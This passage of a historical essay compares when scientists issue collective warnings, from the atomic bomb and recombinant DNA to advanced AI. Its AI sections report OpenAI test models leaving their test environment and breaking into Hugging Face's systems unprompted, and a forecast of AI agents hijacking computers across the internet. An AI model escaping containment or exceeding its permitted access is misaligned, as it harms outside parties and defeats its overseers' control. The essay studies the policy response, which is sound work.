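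The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the coalition issued on 4 March. Its 33 principles repeat the call for a ban on superintelligence and add demands for off-switches, safety tests for chatbots and criminal penalties for some executives. Bengio, Russell and Vardi endorsed it, along with teachers, actors and evangelical pastors. It was a political programme that scientists supported, and no longer mainly a scientists' warning.

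It was also the first of these statements to rely heavily on harm already done. In Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), FLI's Anthony Aguirre said that AI companies had "harmed children and ruined lives at a disturbing scale". One endorser, Megan Garcia, had lost her teenage son to suicide in 2024 after his long conversations with a chatbot. Such cases help explain why parents' groups joined and why a few of the principles concern children. The organisers had been drafting the text in a series of workshops, so these cases did not set its date. The US Defense Department's public dispute with Anthropic that winter did not set it either, because the coalition had finished the declaration shortly before the dispute began, according to The Mainstream's *Pro-Human Declaration outlines roadmap for responsible AI development* (2026).

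The scientists of the International Dialogues met again in London that spring and issued a narrower warning. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported on 3 June that they expected people with little technical skill to gain, within a year, some of the cyberattack abilities of governments. In 2009 the AAAI panel had known of no one who had used AI for such attacks. The London group thought current developments in computer security should alert governments to similar dangers from biology, and eventually from AI systems that people could no longer control.

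## AI warnings after the incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's test models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Within eight weeks, warnings about AI had gone from a cautious letter by employees to public calls by the heads of rival companies to slow development. The break-in does not explain all of this, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the same worry with the government in early June.

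### What triggered the July letter

The employees who published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, but not to slow it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

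The letter gives the automation of AI research, not the break-in, as its reason, and no date is known for the first draft or the first signature. The finished letter is only weak evidence of when work on it began. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The organisers also had to agree on the wording with people at competing companies. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Doing all this in the seven days after 21 July would have been fast.

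A collective warning by OpenAI staff would have been possible. In November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter within a few days to get Altman reinstated as chief executive. Some staff must have known about the break-in before the company disclosed it.

The worry about automated research predated the July incidents. On 3 June OpenAI published a policy blueprint that asked for more oversight of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, Claims Journal (2026) reported. The next day Anthropic published research on the subject and called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The two companies had therefore published most of the letter's argument almost seven weeks before the disclosure.

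A deadline in Washington is another possible trigger. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared four days before the White House's 1 August deadline to develop a framework for AI safety, which is noted in Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). The letter's request begins "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which Mowshowitz reads as a pitch to the White House. Others were trying to influence the same debate. Another open letter had just defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against restricting superintelligence "to a few institutions", Semafor reports. If the organisers were aiming at the deadline, they would have published at about the same time without the break-in.

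Reports of misuse are easier to rule out as a trigger, because the one that received the most attention came out in September. It was Anthropic's account of users who had tried to get help with research relevant to biological weapons.

The break-in helps explain how OpenAI's leaders behaved. Semafor reported that the company "changed tack" after it. On the day the letter appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that AI companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden around these new capability levels", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then endorsed the letter. Most likely, the organisers were already working on a statement, and the break-in brought them more signatures and a friendlier response from management. If the earliest draft turned out to date from 22 July, the break-in would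 instead be the obvious trigger.

According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed by that evening. Many of the employees who had not signed did not work in research, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures.

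### A resignation and its replies

The break-in returned to the news in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, published an investigation of it. On 3 September, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois responded by asking AI companies to negotiate an externally verifiable pact on the pace of development. The California Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* quotes them calling the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They also said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

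Five days later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that Anthropic thought itself the only responsible company and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Some physicists had reasoned similarly about Germany.

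Coxon's resignation soon became something close to a collective warning, as others in the field publicly agreed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces their posts with the times. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post about the end of the decade. He said Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. About three hours later, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI quoted Hubinger's post and called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Other Anthropic employees and a former Google DeepMind researcher also agreed with Coxon.

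The order in which people spoke roughly fits Granovetter's threshold model. Coxon spoke first, after quitting the job he might have lost by speaking. Hubinger needed one person to speak before him, and his seniority then made speaking safer for others. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private, which fits Kuran's theory of hidden opinions. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had stayed anonymous, but in September current employees made much more frightening statements under their own names.

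The order of the posts can't prove that each person was waiting for the previous one to speak. They may all have been responding to the same burst of publicity, since Coxon's post received 24 million views and Hubinger's 40 million. Zeteo also collected posts only from people who agreed, and thousands of their colleagues posted nothing. But the July letter had already shown employees how many others were worried, which should have made speaking out less risky for everyone who read its list of names.

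Coxon told ABC News that he had not hoped for a big response and thought the moment was "ripe" (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). He had noticed conversations about the major risks coming up more often in recent months, perhaps twice a week. If so, opinion inside the companies had been shifting for some time, and his resignation prompted people to voice it.

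### Amodei's essay

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the break-in, which the July letter had not mentioned. He argued that a more capable group of AI agents that similarly disregarded instructions could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

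Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. He compared studying them in those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn so much from current models that one or two more years would greatly reduce the risk.

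His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

Coxon resigned only four days before the essay appeared. The commitment to let outsiders work inside the company probably took longer than that to prepare, so the resignation may have hastened the essay without causing it. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI division and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with Amodei within 24 hours of the essay. Martin calls the essay the most immediate cause of the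 public alarm. He attributes the wider change of opinion to the break-in, the report on biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of more scientists speaking out and more people using AI.

The misuse report probably mattered less than the others. Experts disagreed about it, and Amodei mentions misuse as a general risk of AI but not as one of the two things that changed his mind. The effects of the break-in and faster progress are hard to separate because each made the other more worrying. A small accident is less worrying if next year's models will be about as capable as this year's.

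The threshold model helps to explain why the chief executives could agree so quickly and still not slow down. Once one rival has said that everyone should slow down, the others can say it with little risk. Martin thinks that actually slowing down presents the companies with a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each would be safer if all of them slowed, but any company that slows alone loses ground to the rest. Their threshold for action was therefore high, with each company willing to slow only if nearly the whole industry did.

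### Marketing and coordination

Critics accused the companies of acting in their own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting Amodei set the terms, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also said that companies had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks wrote that if they were really frightened, they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

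The companies' best reply is that an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may be illegal. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. Any one company could still slow down by itself, as Sacks said, but the legal risk weakens his suggestion that the leaders could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence.

Employees responded more directly to the charge that the warnings were marketing. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, said he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still say so once the shares were on sale. Some people did make sacrifices. Coxon gave up his job, and Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

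None of this rules out self-interest. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is more or less what Karpf suspected. A slowdown that applies to every company preserves their ranking, and Anthropic was in the lead. But people can be right about a policy they profit from. Limits on CFCs were a good idea even though DuPont stood to gain from them.

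Some critics complained that the July letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, objected to its opening promise of "a dramatically better future". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the text understated the danger, but thought that asking for the option to "stop" would have lost many signatures. This dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that the letter was a marketing campaign that exaggerated the danger.

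In October, Wang (2026) made a different accusation in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government slowdown. Wang showed that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the July letter organisational support, and traced their leaders and funders to the movement. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a charity that advises donors in the movement.

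Wang also pointed to Congress. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic ranked among the largest sources of donations to both men. (Such rankings include what a company's employees give, so they don't show that the company itself paid.)

The letter clearly had organisers with strong views, as nearly every mass statement does. Linus Pauling refused to name the people who helped him, and the Future of Life Institute ran most of the earlier AI letters. Wang's evidence shows who was ready to use the break-in, a readiness Kingdon would have called policy entrepreneurship. It doesn't show that more than a thousand employees at rival companies were insincere, and the personal and financial ties he describes can't show when the letter was first drafted.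 If the organisers had a draft ready before 21 July, his charge would be partly right, and the break-in would be a weaker explanation for the letter.

### Rival companies and rival countries

The signatories had written that countries as well as companies were under pressure not to slow down alone. President Trump illustrated this pressure on 13 September, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some rules might be necessary but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were raising "things that won't happen". The next day he called the companies' concern "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them.

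The usual answer is that leaders ask for rules when the rules bind their rivals too. Trump's stronger argument was that if Chinese companies kept going while American ones slowed, the most powerful systems might end up under a government the United States could not inspect or trust. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, shared this concern but also wanted "some guardrails". Amodei took it seriously as well. He proposed agreements among democracies before any with authoritarian states, and said it would be difficult to check whether the other side complied.

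Coxon was more hopeful. He expected Chinese researchers to reach the same conclusions because they were trying to build the same technology, and he thought a mutual slowdown should be easy to arrange. Some leading Chinese scientists had been signing warnings with Western colleagues since 2023, but they did not run the government. Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for three American companies, so the letter was little evidence that Chinese companies would slow down.

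China had its own approach to regulating AI, and its companies continued to release powerful models. At least one of them, Moonshot, limited a model's hacking ability as a precaution. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution undid only a small part of the improvement. In November, Moonshot let anyone download the new model.

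Neither government treated July's break-in as a reason to reconsider the AI race. Amodei, like the Franck committee in 1945, saw the American lead as a chance to seek an agreement, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion.

### November and December

In November the main warnings came from assessments and company filings, not from open letters. On 5 November METR, which Anthropic had given access to internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research explained most of the difference. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026).

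Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported that month suggests the concern extended beyond Anthropic.

Routine disclosure, rather than an accident, explains the timing of these reports. METR was carrying out an agreed assessment, and Anthropic had to describe its risks before it could sell shares. Such disclosure can therefore produce a warning without anybody having to decide that the moment is right, much as Ripple's group now publishes every autumn. However, the company being assessed can still withhold part of the evidence.

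On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that the companies told the US government first and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards.

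The findings themselves triggered this statement, as Boyer's result had triggered the biologists' letter in 1973. Like the physicists, the companies went to the government privately and withheld details that an attacker could use. But their warning was narrower than those of September, since it came from two companies and they asked for better encryption rather than slower AI development.

The government's response was also narrower than a general slowdown. According to Digg, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). In their statement, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

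### Was July a warning shot?

The break-in did limited harm. If Amodei was right to extrapolate from these models to stronger ones, it also showed that much greater harm is possible. He had some support, since similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own, showed that the problem was not just one company's carelessness. But his forecast of six to twelve months was a guess, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. The break-in still counts as a warning shot, because it showed that models could attack outsiders without being told to.

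Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such event would settle the matter. The essay begins with a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. In the other groups, each student saw that the others seemed calm and didn't report the smoke.

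Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm creates common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave, so nobody has to risk looking foolish. Smoke may be better evidence of a fire, but it doesn't create that common knowledge. He expected the signs of dangerous AI to resemble smoke, in that each would be open to argument and there would be no moment when everyone agreed it was time to act.

Other people expected accidents to bring about regulation when arguments could not. They reasoned that weak systems would probably fail before strong ones, in ways people could see and survive, and that governments usually regulate after a disaster. Phillip Isola, who signed the 2023 pause letter, had found this view common among people in technology. The July accident was mild, but it was a fair test of this view because it was public and its cause was clear.

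| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Stopped training the model involved and restricted access to it |
| 23 July | Members of Congress | Introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the amended FRONTIER Act |
| Early September | OpenAI | Unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model with "critical" hacking ability |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announced employee-like access for six METR staff |
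| Mid-November | OpenAI | Announced agreements with four outside assessors |

Lieu cited the break-in when he introduced his bill and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". By mid-September leaders of both parties wanted Congress to act, but Superville and Tang found that neither had offered concrete steps. The legislators of 3 September had written three state laws that were stricter than anything Congress had passed, but California and New York had enacted theirs in 2025, so the break-in can't have prompted those.

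The White House took its most forceful action before the disclosure. In June it used export control laws to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass their safeguards against hacking. After July it still let companies decide whether to submit new models for review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that officials might get up to 30 days with a model under this voluntary scheme, and OpenAI did submit Astra. Officials were evidently willing to intervene over a specific security threat, as they were again over cryptography in December, but not to set a pace for the whole industry.

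The companies did more, mostly by letting outsiders observe their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI kept the right to remove confidential information and to ask for delays. These arrangements carry out the first of Amodei's three steps. Outsiders can now check more of what the companies say about safety, which any later agreement to slow down would need.

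OpenAI's handling of Astra is less encouraging. The company's policy had been to pause development at "critical" ability until it had better controls, and several outside experts told *Fortune* that the July models might have reached that level. Six weeks later, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, which it had itself rated critical. It said that Astra required stronger safeguards, so it may have met its own conditions, but an outsider would see little sign of a slowdown. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

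Yudkowsky was right that the event would remain open to argument. The president called the companies' alarm a hoax, and even the employees' letter a week after the disclosure didn't mention the break-in. Yudkowsky was less right about the people who build AI. By mid-September many of them had said in public that the danger was real, and the heads of four rival companies had agreed that the industry should slow down. The break-in alone probably did not make it acceptable to speak, since seven weeks passed before the rush of statements, which followed one researcher's resignation and a senior colleague's reply. This is close to Yudkowsky's account of how an alarm works, except that people supplied the alarm themselves.

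The July incidents were the warning shot some people had hoped for. By early December they had led to bills, inspectors and wide agreement, but no slowdown in AI development. Five months may be too soon to judge. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the British paper on the ozone hole, and the nuclear test ban came nine years after the Bravo test. But at the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 200-fold in 28 months.

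## The cases side by side: timing, triggers and results

Seven of the ten dangers in the table have caused some harm of the kind scientists described, and in six of those seven the first joint warning came before the harm. So scientists do not usually wait for harm to occur before they warn collectively. But there are few cases, and the count depends on what one treats as a separate case, a first statement and a harm.

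| Case | First statement | Mass statement | First harm | Lead time | Likely trigger | Role of rivals | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Franck Report, 11 June 1945 | Scientists' groups, autumn 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 56 days | News that officials were deciding on the bomb's use | Germany's defeat made objecting easier | No surprise attack on Japan | Rejected |
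| Hydrogen bomb | Advisory committee, October 1949 | None (12 physicists in February 1950) | Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954 | 4 years 4 months | Official request for advice | Soviet test led to calls for the bomb | Do not rush to build it | Rejected |
| Fallout and nuclear war | Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 9 July 1955 | Pauling's petition, 1957–58 | Castle Bravo | −16 months | Castle Bravo | The arms race was the danger | Renounce war; later, stop tests | Partial test ban, 1963 |
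| Recombinant DNA | Singer and Söll's letter, 1973 | None | None known | None | Boyer's result | None | Study the risks; in 1974, pause | Pause observed, then rules |
| Ozone | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | None | Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | About 11 years | Their own calculation | None | Ban CFC sprays | US ban, 1978; treaty, 1987 |
| Climate | President's advisers, 1965 | World Scientists' Warning, 1992 | Gradual, with no agreed date | Positive but undated | White House review | None in 1965 | Later, cut emissions | Carbon dioxide kept rising |
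| Gain-of-function research | Call for talks, December 2013 | Cambridge Working Group, July 2014 | None, or COVID-19 in 2019 | None, or about 6 years | In 2014, publicised accidents | None | Curtail experiments until assessed | Three-year funding pause |
| Embryo editing | Lanphier and co-authors, 12 March 2015 | Over 100 Chinese scientists, November 2018 | Edited twins, announced November 2018 | 3 years 8 months | News of a forthcoming paper | None | Stop editing embryos | One scientist defied it; laws followed |
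| Mirror life | 38 authors, 12 December 2024 | None | None | None | A finished review | None | Halt work towards mirror organisms | Known work stopped |
| Advanced AI | Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | The same letter | OpenAI break-in, disclosed 21 July 2026 | 3 years 4 months | New products | Companies were racing; Trump later cited China | Six-month pause | No pause |

The Franck Report of 11 June 1945 preceded the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August by 56 days. Bertrand Russell released his manifesto on 9 July 1955, 16 months and 8 days after the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, so its lead time is negative. The gene-editing warning of 12 March 2015 came just over 44 months before He Jiankui announced the birth of the twins in November 2018.

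Choosing the dates is harder. The ozone hole was growing before anyone reported it, so the ozone warning came less than 11 years before the damage itself. The AI pause letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and some of that harm came before the break-in. If Leo Szilard's secrecy plan of March 1939, which several physicists privately supported, counted as the first statement about the atomic bomb, the lead time would be more than six years instead of 56 days.

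### Which triggers fit

Demonstrated harm triggered only one of the ten warnings, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Even then, the Bravo accident became a reason for alarm only after Joseph Rotblat analyzed the fallout. A public event best explains one other warning, the Cambridge Working Group's statement on gain-of-function research. A rival state's progress didn't directly trigger any of the warnings, although the Soviet atomic test of 1949 forced American advisers to take a position on the hydrogen bomb. Fear of Germany helped Szilard win support for secrecy in 1939, but for most of the war it kept physicists quiet.

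An official decision or request prompted three of the remaining eight: the Franck Report, the advice against the hydrogen bomb and the climate warning of 1965. A new finding or ability prompted the other five. These five triggers vary widely and include an experiment, a calculation, a review and the launch of commercial products. The release of GPT-4 could also be classed as a public event, which would leave four in this group.

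In the biological cases, the first people to worry often worked in neighbouring fields rather than at the centre of the research. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) describes how microbiologists, who were used to safety rules, warned about experiments by biochemists who had never learned to handle germs. In 1972, for instance, the virologist Andrew Lewis asked his institute whether he could withhold a hybrid virus from laboratories that weren't equipped for it. Similarly, epidemiologists led the criticism of the influenza experiments, and the investigation of mirror life began with Kevin Esvelt, who was not trying to build it.

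Grace found a likely reason in her study of Asilomar. Paul Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists considered their own experiments safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg to object to his plans, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. So the person best placed to start a warning about their own field may be someone who understands the research but whose work doesn't depend on the experiment in question.

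### Private first, public later

First statements generally came before the harm, with the manifesto as the exception. Six of the ten cases had a mass statement, but only three of those statements closely followed a public event: the laboratory accidents of 2014, the birth of the edited twins, and the release of GPT-4.

The scientists' campaign of autumn 1945 only partly fits the pattern. Most of its members joined because of Hiroshima, but they spoke out because of the May-Johnson bill. Pauling's petition came three years after the Bravo test, and no single event explains its date. Organisers mostly timed the climate petitions to coincide with anniversaries and diplomatic meetings. Later AI statements don't fit well either. The 2025 call to ban superintelligence followed no particular event, and employees were probably already preparing their July 2026 letter when OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

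The AI case also departs from the usual sequence, in which a small private statement comes before a large public one. The pause letter was both the first clear warning and a mass statement. AI researchers had discussed the danger for years, but their earlier joint statements on advanced AI were reassuring or very mild. Starting with a thousand names is also much easier online than it was for Linus Pauling, who collected signatures by post.

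### Recounting the cases

Six cases have a lead time measurable in months: −16, 2, 40, 44, 52 and about 132. The average is 42 months, but it falls to 24 without ozone and rises to 54 without the manifesto. The median is also 42 months, but removing any one case moves it only to 40 or 44. Six cases are still too few to predict how much notice the next warning will give.

The one negative lead time depends on counting the hydrogen bomb and its fallout as separate cases. Physicists advised against building the hydrogen bomb in 1949, more than four years before the harm from the Bravo test of one. If the bomb and its fallout are counted as a single case, that advice is its first statement, and no case has a negative lead time.

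A stricter definition of harm has a similar effect. If harm means injury or damage on roughly the scale the scientists feared, the manifesto has no lead time, because the hydrogen-bomb war it described never happened. The edited twins don't count unless the editing made them seriously ill, and the OpenAI break-in was much too small. Only the atomic bomb, ozone and climate remain. Scientists warned first in all three, but three cases are too few to support a rule, especially since ozone and climate are about pollution and neither warning came from scientists about their own field.

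### Dangers without a warning

All ten cases are here because scientists issued a warning. They are useful for studying what warnings have in common, but they can't show how often dangerous research leads scientists to warn. Measuring that would also require cases in which scientists said nothing.

In April 1915, poison gas met the conditions for all three candidate triggers: victims, a public event and a rival to fear. Yet chemists mostly joined the gas warfare effort. International agreements already banned poisoned weapons when the German army, supervised by the chemist Fritz Haber, released about 168 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium and killed hundreds of soldiers. The attack caused immediate outrage, but Bunsen-Magazin (2019) notes that this was short-lived, and Britain made its own gas attack that September.

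Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, estimates that thousands of chemists in all the main warring countries willingly worked on poison gas. He names Hermann Staudinger as a notable exception but describes no joint protest. Haber's institute in Berlin grew from fewer than 20 employees to almost 2,000. Its scientists included James Franck, who thirty years later led the committee that argued against a surprise atomic attack, and Otto Hahn, who signed the Göttingen declaration against nuclear weapons in 1957.

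Franck's and Hahn's later conduct suggests that character doesn't decide who warns. In 1915 their country was at war, and Haber believed that patriotism replaced ordinary ethics in wartime. Franck's committee met after Germany had surrendered, and Hahn signed in peacetime. Staying silent also did little harm to chemists' careers. Haber received a Nobel Prize in 1919 for making ammonia, and the first president of the international chemists' union had run France's offensive gas programme.

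The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted much longer. Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, months after Pollack's telephone call to Berg. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a small group of senior scientists from the Academy of Sciences helped to keep it going in breach of the treaty that took effect in 1975. A former manager estimated that the programme employed about 70,000 people (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology), but no group of them warned the world.

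In 1979, anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The accident was a warning shot, unless the term requires that people respond. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recalls that a senior British official still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous" that year. Western governments learned the full scale of the Soviet programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, acting individually and from the safety of another country.

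Including these two programmes, scientists warned before the first harm in six cases out of nine, rather than six out of seven. The true share is probably lower, because silence leaves little evidence. We might still not know that Soviet biologists stayed silent if the Soviet Union had survived. Historians have learned far more about its biological weapons programme from interviews with former participants than from declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

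Silence is also common in fields where scientists did issue warnings. Cobb describes how Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, privately told a friend that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, the experiment that had alarmed Pollack. Crick never said so in public, apparently because he had been criticised for earlier remarks on social questions and had decided he had no talent for such questions.

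### Warnings that were wrong

Warnings can also be excessive, and a list of famous ones tends to leave out those that proved unfounded. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* also lacks such cases. It covers fourteen hazards for which governments had warnings and didn't act, including radiation (injuries reported from 1896) and asbestos (a credible warning in 1898). The editors asked industry for examples of governments acting unnecessarily but received none they thought suitable.

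Hansen and Tickner looked for such mistakes in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume. (This is Steffen Hansen, not the climate scientist James Hansen.) They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checked each against reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted an alarm as false only if it had led to regulation and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk didn't exist.

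| Their verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Still undecided | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a feared swine flu epidemic, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. The real risks included ozone loss and global warming, which critics had dismissed as scares.

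The figure of four false positives out of 88 may understate how common they are. Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), labelled some risks "real" without evidence that they had harmed anyone or could do so, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. The undecided cases matter even more. Of the 32 cases classified as either real or false, one in eight was false. If all the undecided cases also proved harmless, more than half of these and the undecided cases together would be false.

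On the other hand, the list came mostly from writers who thought society overreacted to risks, so it should contain an unusually large share of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also counted mistaken regulations, not mistaken warnings. The false claim that the measles vaccine caused autism frightened many parents, but it is not among their four cases because no government restricted the vaccine.

Swine flu is the closest of the four to a collective warning by scientists. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic they feared never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease, which was several times more common among the vaccinated. By mid-December,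 107 cases of the disease and six deaths had been reported.

The experts had reasonable grounds for alarm, but their remedy made the mistake much more damaging. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA also feared something that didn't happen, but they asked only for a short pause in a few experiments.

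Even the recombinant DNA warning had some merit. Grace concludes that the accidental dangers were close to non-existent, but she points out that someone can sensibly call for caution about a disaster they think unlikely. If ten unrelated warnings each describe a disaster with a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 35% chance that none will happen, even if every estimate is right. The 1974 letter also asked scientists not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. A decade later, the top priority of Soviet weapons laboratories was to make germs such as plague resistant to antibiotics. Asilomar's organisers had left weapons off the agenda, so their warning covered deliberate misuse too little, and it also overstated the danger from accidents.

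### What the warnings achieved

Timing alone explains very little about whether a warning succeeds. Scientists who warned before the harm occurred sometimes got nearly everything they asked for and sometimes got nothing. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium, and work towards mirror bacteria appears to have stopped, but American officials rejected the Franck Report and the advice against the hydrogen bomb. Pauling's petition came late and still contributed to a treaty.

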